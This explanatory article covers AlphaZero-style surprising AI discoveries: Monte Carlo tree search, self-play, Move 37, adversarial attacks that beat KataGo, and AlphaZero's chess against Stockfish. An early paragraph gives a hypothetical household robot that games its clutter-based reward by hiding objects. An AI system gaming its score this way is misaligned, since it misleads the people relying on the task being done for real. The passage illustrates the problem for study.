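# AlphaZero Moments: When AI Finds Strategies That Surprise Experts, and What This Shows About Its Capability

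## What the phrase means and how AlphaZero works

An AlphaZero moment occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system, without copying people, produces a result that experts thought unlikely or wrong but that tests show to be better than known practice. The name comes from AlphaZero, a program that Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2017. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with no human games to study, and defeated a champion program in each. "Move 37" has come to mean much the same thing, though it originally referred to a stone that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, placed in the second game of its March 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000.

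People now use both names beyond board games. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that DeepMind's coding system AlphaEvolve had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that when ChatGPT solved a 1966 problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered. The opening post of *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, uses the name for an AI that has "creative, highly effective ideas that no human would ever consider". In the same discussion, the main developer of KataGo, a strong Go program, doubts that Move 37 is the best example of the idea.

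### Three conditions, and two things that fall short

The definition sets three conditions, and each needs its own evidence. Expert opinion has to date from before the result, or from the first reaction to it, because people tend to misremember their earlier views afterwards. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion points out that people used to deny that computers had "intuition" without defining the word, then took whatever AlphaGo had done to be intuition once it had won. Showing that the idea is better requires a test that does not depend on anyone's taste, such as a match, a count of arithmetic steps, a checked proof or an experiment. Showing that the system did not copy the idea requires knowing what it learned from, which is easy for a program that began with only the rules of a game but much harder for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

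A record score can meet the second condition without meeting the first. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. Those scores don't show whether MuZero found any way of playing that experts had thought wrong, because a program can also set a record with familiar play by reacting faster and making fewer mistakes.

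A surprising error, by contrast, is new but no better than what people already did. Even a random move can unsettle a champion. Some errors also earn a high score, which makes them easier to mistake for discoveries. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. The robot might push things under tables or into the wrong cabinets, which would raise its score without making the house any tidier.

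### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth playing. The other is an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaGo used a policy network for the moves and a separate value network for the estimate. AlphaZero does both jobs with one network, but people still use the two names.

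These guesses are quick and often wrong, so the program checks them by looking ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores moves that look promising or have rarely been tried. *AlphaViT* (2024), a paper on a related game-playing program, describes the steps. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play, choosing moves for both sides, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once. The program then goes back along the line and updates, for each move, the number of times the search has tried it and the average of the estimates that followed. After a fixed number of simulations (800 per move during AlphaZero's training), the program plays a move in the actual game.

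At each position *s* along the way, the search examines the move *a* for which this sum is largest:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average estimate from the simulations that have gone through the move so far, so this part favours moves that have turned out well. P(s,a) is the probability from the policy network. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried this move. The fraction is large for a neglected move and shrinks each time the search tries it, so the network's first guess matters a lot early on and little once evidence has built up. The factor c sets how much weight exploration gets against the average, and it grows slowly during a search. With the values that Schrittwieser and colleagues used in MuZero, it starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

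In an invented example, the search has visited a position 100 times and c is 1.25. The policy network gave one move a probability of 50 per cent, and the search has tried it 70 times, with an average result of 0.10. Its sum is 0.10 + 0.09, or 0.19. The network gave a second move a probability of only 2 per cent, and the search has tried it once, also with a result of 0.10. Its sum is 0.10 + 0.125, about 0.23, so the search tries the second move next. If the new estimate is −0.30, that move's average drops to −0.10 and the search goes back to the first move. If the estimate is +0.50, the average rises to 0.30 and the search keeps returning to the second move despite its low initial probability.

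The policy term, P(s,a), makes the search practical. An older version of the rule, which *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) presents alongside the newer one, lacks this term. Under that version, an untried move gets an infinite score, so the program must try every move once before it tries any move twice. On an empty Go board, with 361 points and the option to pass, trying each move once would use nearly half of 800 simulations. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero, guided by a policy network, examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the champion chess program it defeated. They add that averaging also helps, because the network's errors in judging single positions tend to cancel out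 over many of them.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the highest average, because a high average over two or three visits may be luck. A move collects hundreds of visits only if it keeps doing well.

### How the network learns

Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error, making behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. AlphaZero uses a form called self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The network's parameters start at random values, so the first games are close to random. At every turn, the program runs its search and picks a move with probability proportional to its visit count. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

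Each position from the game then becomes a lesson. Along with the position the program stores the share of visits π(a) that the search gave to each move, and the final result z. Training adjusts the parameters to make this quantity smaller, where *v* is the network's estimate of the result and p(a) its probability for each move:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

This formula leaves out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The squared term falls as the estimate gets closer to the game's actual result. The sum falls as the network's probabilities get closer to the shares from the search. In effect, the network learns to predict in a single pass what the search needed 800 simulations to work out. The next search starts from these better predictions, so it can look further ahead, and the network then trains on its results.

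Search made AlphaGo Zero, the program that introduced this loop, much stronger than its network alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) reports ratings for both on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, reached 3,055. With search, the program reached 5,185.

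A loop like this could get stuck repeating the same kinds of moves. To prevent that, AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy probabilities at the start of each search during training, so the search occasionally tries moves the network rates poorly. If such a move does well, the search visits it more, and the network learns to give it a higher probability even without the noise. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" that eventually amount to new ideas. Each discovery takes little insight, but making millions of them takes a great deal of computing. For chess alone, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them.

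### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind reached this design by removing human help in stages. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of expert human players, then improved through reinforcement learning. Its value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. AlphaGo judged a position by combining the value network's estimate with the results of fast simulated games played from that position.

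AlphaGo Zero used neither the human games nor the fast simulated ones, and after three days of self-play it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. To compare self-play with imitation, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had no part in the work, said in Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) that a system that learns to imitate humans can at best imitate humans.

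Later the same year, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, which isn't true of chess. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry. It also allowed for draws and used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise. Its designers still gave it the rules, a board encoding suited to those rules, the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum game length. They also trained a separate copy for each game.

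In 2019, MuZero also did without the rules when looking ahead. AlphaZero's search had used them to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of a game. MuZero used a learned model instead. One part of its network turns the board or screen into an internal set of numbers, another predicts how those numbers change after a move and what reward follows, and a third gives the policy and the value. The internal numbers need not correspond to a real board, as long as the predictions are right. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. MuZero still got the legal moves for the current turn and the final result from the actual game, so its training still included a reliable score.

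### Language models, verifiers and Lean

Most of the recent surprises come from language models, which learn in a different order. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text from a vast body of human writing. At that stage, researchers call it a base model. Developers then usually use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems, especially in mathematics and programming. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), observes that in this second stage models develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back over them. AlphaGo also began with human examples, but only of Go. A language model starts with a large share of what people have written on every subject, which makes it far more versatile but also makes it hard to rule out that a "new" idea was already in its training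 data. Dharna and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over whether such models can produce new knowledge or only fill in gaps between things in their training data.

Learning by trial and error requires a way to judge each attempt. A verifier is a reliable automatic check of whether an output is right or how good it is. The rules of Go are a verifier because they determine who has won. In programming, a set of tests is a verifier because the code either passes or fails. Prose has no such check, which Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), gives as one reason why models have improved so much faster at code than at writing. Mathematicians often ask a second language model to check a proof, but this check isn't reliable enough to count as a verifier. According to Castelvecchi, such models miss many errors and report others that do not exist.

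In mathematics, the strongest verifier is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A person or a machine first has to write the theorem and the argument in Lean. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, however persuasive it may sound in English. It cannot check whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant, so people still have to read the statement. Lean also could not yet express all of mathematics in May 2026, when Castelvecchi described volunteers painstakingly extending its range. First Proof, a trial in February 2026 in which specialists set questions from their own unpublished work, showed the difference a checker makes. Only one of the AI solutions had been verified in Lean, and three months later nobody could say whether some of the others were correct. DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem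 by writing its proofs in Lean from the start. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, since it combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search.

### Two readings

An AlphaZero moment can be read as a sign of general ability, meaning that a system that finds what experts missed in one field can also make discoveries in others. Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* leans toward this reading, describing the two programs as proof that a single algorithm can learn to discover new knowledge in a range of settings. The same moment can also be read as showing what search and learning do on a well-defined task, with clear options and a reliable score. Nautilus described AlphaGo Zero's method in these terms, as effective mainly for finding the best of an enormous number of possibilities.

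AlphaZero fits either description. One algorithm mastered three games but, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. Transfer, the use of ability gained on one task to do well on a different one, would distinguish the two readings. If the first is right, systems should carry their skill into fields where they had little practice and where answers are hard to check. If the second is right, surprises should be common where there is a good verifier and rare where there is none.

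## Go: Move 37 and what followed

Go produced both the first famous AlphaZero moment and the best-studied weakness of a superhuman program. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. A player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each. Dean estimates that the full game tree has roughly 10^360 positions, far too many to search. According to Google DeepMind, the strongest programs before AlphaGo played only at the level of human amateurs.

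Lee Sedol was one of the world's best Go players when AlphaGo played him in Seoul in March 2016. Little in AlphaGo's earlier games suggested what it would play there. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, its style then often looked human.

### The fifth-line shoulder hit

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. The usual reason is territory. After a hit on the fourth line, the defender builds a wall along the third and keeps the two lines of points beneath it. After a hit on the fifth line, the defender keeps three lines, which players conventionally considered too much to give up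 for influence over the centre.

AlphaGo, playing Black, played a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Dean notes that in the documentary about the match, the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play the move. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues, including Marc Lanctot. Lanctot remembers that Baker paused, tried to work out the reason for the move, and said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. For the next hour or two, the people in the room were unsure where the game was going.

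Lee took more than 12 minutes of his two hours to reply, and lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until he saw this move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said. According to Holloway's *AlphaGo*, Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to an earlier version of the program, told Demis Hassabis that watching it had freed his mind from the shackles of tradition. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

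The evidence that Move 37 surprised experts is good. Silver and Lanctot spoke years later, but the commentators reacted on camera before anyone knew who would win. The evidence that the move was better than the alternatives is weaker. AlphaGo won three other games without it, so it might well have won game two with an ordinary move, and a single game can't show how good one move was. Later practice adds a little evidence, since Silver says that players now consider the idea reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Hassabis goes much further and writes that Move 37 signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems, but no result in Go could have established that they would transfer to science.

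### Where the 1 in 10,000 comes from

Dean explains that the famous figure is the probability AlphaGo's imitation network gave Move 37. This was the policy network after it had been trained on about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server, but before any self-play. The figure therefore estimates how often such players would choose the move, not how good the move was or whether Lee would have found it with enough time. There are about 250 legal moves at a turn, so many must have tiny probabilities, and most of those moves are bad.

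The figure helps show that AlphaGo was not copying human play. The network trained on human games gave the move a low probability, but the rest of the program led AlphaGo to play it anyway. That network was also weak on its own, winning only 11 per cent of games against Pachi, an older open-source program. After more than a million games of self-play, an improved version won 85 per cent. The value network was trained on another 30 million games of self-play by this improved version. AlphaGo's search, though, still used the original network, trained on human games, to suggest moves.

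A tiny starting probability can delay a move for a long time without ruling it out. AlphaZero's search next tries the move with the largest sum of average result and exploration bonus, here with c set to 1.25. In an invented position with only two moves, a familiar move has a starting probability of 50 per cent and an average result of 0.04, slightly better than even. A strange move has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, and its average counts as 0 because the search has never tried it.

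After 10,000 simulations, all starting with the familiar move, the strange move's sum is 1.25 × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.0125. The familiar move's sum is about 0.046, so the search keeps choosing it. The two sums become equal, at about 0.042, only after about 112,000 simulations, and the search then tries the strange move for the first time.

Suppose the value network rates the resulting position at 0.15. The strange move's sum rises to 0.17, and the search tries it again next. If the second estimate is −0.10, the average falls to 0.025, the sum drops to about 0.039, and the search returns to the familiar move. But if the estimates settle around 0.12 as the search looks further ahead, nearly every new simulation goes through the strange move. After about 112,000 more simulations, it has more visits than the familiar move, and the program plays it.

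The search tries an unlikely move much sooner when the likely ones look worse. If the familiar move's average were −0.02 rather than 0.04, the strange move would get its first trial after about 720 simulations.

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo as a combination of existing methods at very large scale, with a lot of careful engineering. Dean basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer in the documentary who calls it "a really very, very simple program".

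### Lee's move 78

Lee produced his own surprise in game four with move 78, wedging a white stone between two of AlphaGo's black ones. The program's play then went wrong, and Lee won. It was the only loss in AlphaGo's 74 official games. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) reports that Silver cancelled his plans for the next day so the team could look for a fault, but they found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou told the outlet that the "bug" was simply that Lee had found an ingenious move.

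One possible reason a strong program would miss such a move is that its search spends little time on moves it rates as unlikely, and some of those are good. AlphaGo had to predict Lee's replies as well as choose its own moves. If the policy network gave his best reply a tiny probability, the search could have run out of time before examining it properly. Antonoglou's remark doesn't confirm this, but the same mechanism delayed the strange move in the example.

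Move 78 is also a reason to be careful in drawing conclusions from Move 37, because a human with two hours on the clock found a move that the strongest Go program in the world handled badly.

### Corner patterns, learned and dropped

AlphaGo had studied human games, so its ideas could have been recombinations of what people had played. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, which makes it a cleaner test of whether a program can find its own ideas. Joseki are standard corner sequences that generations of experts have refined. Silver says that in 40 days of training the program discovered every joseki that humans played, then dropped some in favour of its own. His example is the knight's move pincer, which players had thought was a great idea and for which the program found a different continuation.

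The rediscovery shows that much of human Go theory was sound, because a program with no access to it arrived at the same sequences. The later departures are closer to an AlphaZero moment, but they also need careful interpretation. Self-play shows which sequence a program plays more often, not how much better that sequence is, so a joseki that AlphaGo Zero gave up may be only slightly worse than its replacement. Professionals evidently valued the new sequences, since according to Silver they studied them, and the sequences became the new norms in top-level competition.

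### Whether human players improved

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines the effect on human play. The researchers took 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the program's preferred move. If those chances were 48 and 51 per cent, say, the human move fell 3 percentage points short. To measure novelty, the researchers looked for moves that had not appeared in earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals' moves fell short by less, and new moves became more common and more closely associated with good play.

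An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), used the same kind of shortfall, called the Human-AI Gap, to investigate what players had learned from. At first, players could only study AlphaGo's games. Later, they could run AI programs at home and see how the programs evaluated any position. The improvement came after players gained access to these programs. Professionals seem to have learned less from watching a brilliant move than from being able to test thousands of alternatives.

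*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), written by a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, argues that Shin and colleagues' own data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. Their measure is also hard to interpret because an AI program grades the play, so professionals who memorise openings the program rates highly will score well in the opening whether or not they understand it. Results between professionals can't show whether play improved either, because win rates would stay the same if everyone improved together.

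Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured style instead of quality. They treat a position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. The open-source program KataGo estimates who will own each point at the end of the game, then repeats the estimate with an extra stone on a random empty point. Two parts of the board have a strong link if they are close together and many such extra stones change the estimated ownership of both. The researchers summarize all these links in one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, which they call strategic tension. It is high when many parts of the board depend on one another, so a single move can change the fate of several groups.

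In professional games, tension stayed fairly level from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals are now close to the AI programs on this measure. General improvement wouldn't explain the rise, because among human players tension falls as rank goes up. Professionals also don't seem to be copying the programs' surface habits. The varied tournament programs in the study tend to play farther from the previous move than humans do, but since 2016 professionals have played slightly closer to it.

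Something besides AlphaGo probably contributed to the rise in novelty, because it began eight years before the Lee match, when Go programs still played at amateur strength and had little to teach professionals. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research in which AI led players to converge on fewer patterns. That is compatible with more novelty, since many players can learn the same move even when it is new to the historical record.

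In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. He received a two-stone handicap and extra time because, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains, humans can no longer compete with top AI on even terms. He lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, published in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* took the result as an encouraging sign of human capabilities. The match gives some idea of how far top players trail AI in even games, but it can't show how much of Shin's strength he owes to AI, because no champion from before 2016 played KataGo with two extra stones.

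### How to beat a superhuman program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes another way to beat KataGo, without a handicap. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to defeat it. The adversary used the same kind of network and search as AlphaZero, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own policy network because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's policy network for KataGo's turns, so it could look for positions in which KataGo in particular would make mistakes. The researchers could run KataGo on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

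Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned little from losing every game to a strong version. They then moved it up to later versions and to versions that searched more.

The first weakness the adversary found was close to a technicality. The adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9 per cent of its games this way against KataGo playing without search. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the outcome, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

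The new adversary found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player can see the danger coming, but KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. Often the estimate collapses only one move before KataGo loses the group.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, although Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. KataGo lost 82 per cent of 50 games with a million simulations per move, and 72 per cent with ten million. Extra search therefore helps, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

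The adversary plays terrible Go and loses to amateurs. Its training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's and taught it about only one opponent. But the trick is simple enough for people to use. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, which share the weakness.

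### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from positions where such a ring was already forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated program, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows the best-known results and how much search the defended program used.

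| Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | Simulations per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 (Wang and colleagues) | Original adversary, trained further | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 | New adversary using a "gift" | 91% | 512 |
| The same, December 2023 | New ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
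| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Different network design | New ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift," a new kind of blunder, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could take one back. But a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This is odd because KataGo trained under that rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids.

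For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it found another way to win, and repeated this nine times. By the end, KataGo rarely lost to the earlier adversaries but still lost to new ones, all of which used rings that differed in size, position, or the stones inside. To a human, these differences are subtle and the right defence is about equally easy each time. Even so, the low win rate against KataGo at 4,096 simulations shows that the training gave it some protection against an attacker with little computing power. The separate adversary had used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender.

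The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which then fails on a long loop. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Given enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals, but it also lost to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack, but they now consider self-play the more likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an attack that those copies don't tend to use.

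If that is right, the remedy is a greater variety of opponents, but finding new attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computing, or training against populations of different players.

### Above and below human level at one game

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single rating can describe this cycle, because a rating system such as Elo assumes that players can be ranked roughly in order of strength. KataGo's high rating comes from games in which its opponents were trying to play good Go, and it is accurate for such games. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win a short match against KataGo. Outside such games, Pelrine could give KataGo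 nine stones and still win. The two men faced different versions of KataGo, but that can hardly explain the contrast.

"Superhuman" therefore describes the program's play in positions that normally arise. Self-play covers those positions in enormous detail, which is why it can find a fifth-line shoulder hit or a better corner sequence that people had missed for centuries. In positions that self-play rarely reaches, the program can fail at something as basic as noticing that an opponent is about to capture its stones. People learn a general rule for what makes a group safe, and can apply it to a ring they've never seen before. KataGo's repeated failures on slightly altered rings suggest that its network has learned something narrower, which gives the right answer in almost all the positions that self-play reaches.

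Strong players have studied AI moves for years and kept many of them, so the discoveries are real despite KataGo's failure to protect its ring of stones. But that failure shows that a program's own confidence is weak evidence for a surprising move. KataGo put its chances of winning above 99 per cent when the ring was about to be captured, and it used the same kind of value network that can pick out a brilliant move from thousands of dull ones.

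## Chess: AlphaZero's style and what players learned from it

Computers already played chess far better than people when AlphaZero appeared. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 professionals prepared for tournaments with Stockfish, a free program stronger than any of them. If AlphaZero found good moves that experts thought were bad, the programs they studied with had missed them too.

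Stockfish judged positions with a formula that programmers and strong players had written by hand. The formula scored features such as pieces, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results. Stockfish's search method, alpha-beta, abandoned a line of play as soon as it could prove that another was better. AlphaZero instead judged positions with its neural network and searched with Monte Carlo tree search.

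### Two matches against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drawn 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues found that it had overtaken Stockfish after four of its nine hours of training. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, called the four-hour figure highly misleading in a comment that Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate its training games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do four hours of that work.

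Romstad also thought the score meant little. Each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard to make it spend extra time at critical moments. The version of Stockfish used was a year old, ran on more threads (parallel streams of calculation) than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had the equivalent of his laptop. That was an exaggeration, since AlphaZero played on a single machine with four of Google's chips and Stockfish used 64 threads.

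A year later the journal *Science* published a longer test. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship it had won in 2016, and let both programs manage their own time. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports that Stockfish also had much more memory and a database of solved endgames.

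| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's memory for positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |

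With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64 to 57 per cent, which reduced its Elo lead from about 100 points to about 50. The share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent, as Romstad had predicted. Longer thinking time may account for some of the change, but the 2017 conditions probably made AlphaZero's lead look larger than it was. Even so, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 under conditions close to those Stockfish's developers would have chosen.

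AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with an opening book, a stored list of good early moves. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played black. AlphaZero lost some of those games because the researchers made it vary its opening moves at random to avoid repeating the same game.

The hardware complaint is harder to settle, because Stockfish could not run on AlphaZero's chips. The best evidence comes from games in which AlphaZero had less thinking time than Stockfish. It still won with a tenth as much, and Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Giving Stockfish ten times as long is much like giving it a computer ten times as fast, so AlphaZero's chips would have to provide more than a tenfold advantage to explain the result. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, noted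 that the newly released Stockfish 10 might still have done better.

### What was new in the play

Chess players give each piece a rough value: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for the queen. Beginners learn not to give up more than they get back. Strong players do sacrifice pieces, but usually for something they can calculate, such as a forced checkmate. AlphaZero often gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, with no quick return. In exchange, its own pieces had more squares to move to and its opponent's had fewer. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan for their book *Game Changer*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote him as saying that the program's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king with purpose and power".

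Peter Heine Nielsen writes in *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (2019) that most experts would have thought such sacrifices impossible against Stockfish until they saw them work. He headed the analytical team of Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, so he knew what experts believed, but he was writing two years after the event. The grandmasters Doggers interviewed that first week were mostly amazed by the score, though Maxime Vachier-Lagrave also described a pattern in which Stockfish would rate its position as fine for about 20 moves while AlphaZero was already winning.

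AlphaZero also tended to advance the rook's pawn on the king's side, at the edge of the board, up to the enemy king and leave it there. The pawn limits where the king can move for the rest of the game, even after the queens are exchanged. Pete noticed similar pawns in the games of Lc0, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Lc0 was trained separately, so the idea was not an accident of one training run, though two programs that learn the same way could share a bias.

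AlphaZero also treated its king differently. Players usually shelter the king behind a row of pawns by castling, a special move that shifts king and rook together. Sadler and Regan found that AlphaZero put more weight than older programs on how many free squares its king had. Similarly, in shogi, AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, a professional who had held all seven major shogi titles, said that this went against shogi theory and looked perilous, but that the program stayed in control.

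Much of the rest was familiar. AlphaZero found and often played the 12 most popular human openings during self-play, and it arrived at standard ideas about pawn structure and king safety. Kasparov was pleased that its dynamic style resembled his own. Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) remarks that many weak players already liked some of the supposedly new ideas, "though perhaps not for the right reasons". AlphaZero added evidence that these ideas work against a nearly flawless defender, and in many more positions than strong players had believed.

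### One game: a pawn down for 31 moves

Nielsen analyses a game in which AlphaZero played White against Stockfish. On move 6, one of Stockfish's pawns captured a pawn, and Stockfish then defended it, so AlphaZero was a pawn behind almost from the start. By move 19, that Stockfish pawn was two squares from AlphaZero's edge of the board, where it could become a queen. Another pawn guarded it, and AlphaZero had no pawn that could block its path.

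AlphaZero spent most of the next nine moves finding better squares for its pieces, though most players would feel they had to act quickly. Stockfish's king was still in the middle of the board, and one of its bishops was stuck behind its own pawn. On move 28, AlphaZero moved a rook one square sideways, behind its central pawn. The move threatened nothing, but it took away Stockfish's best plan, which was to free the bishop by pushing the pawn in front of it.

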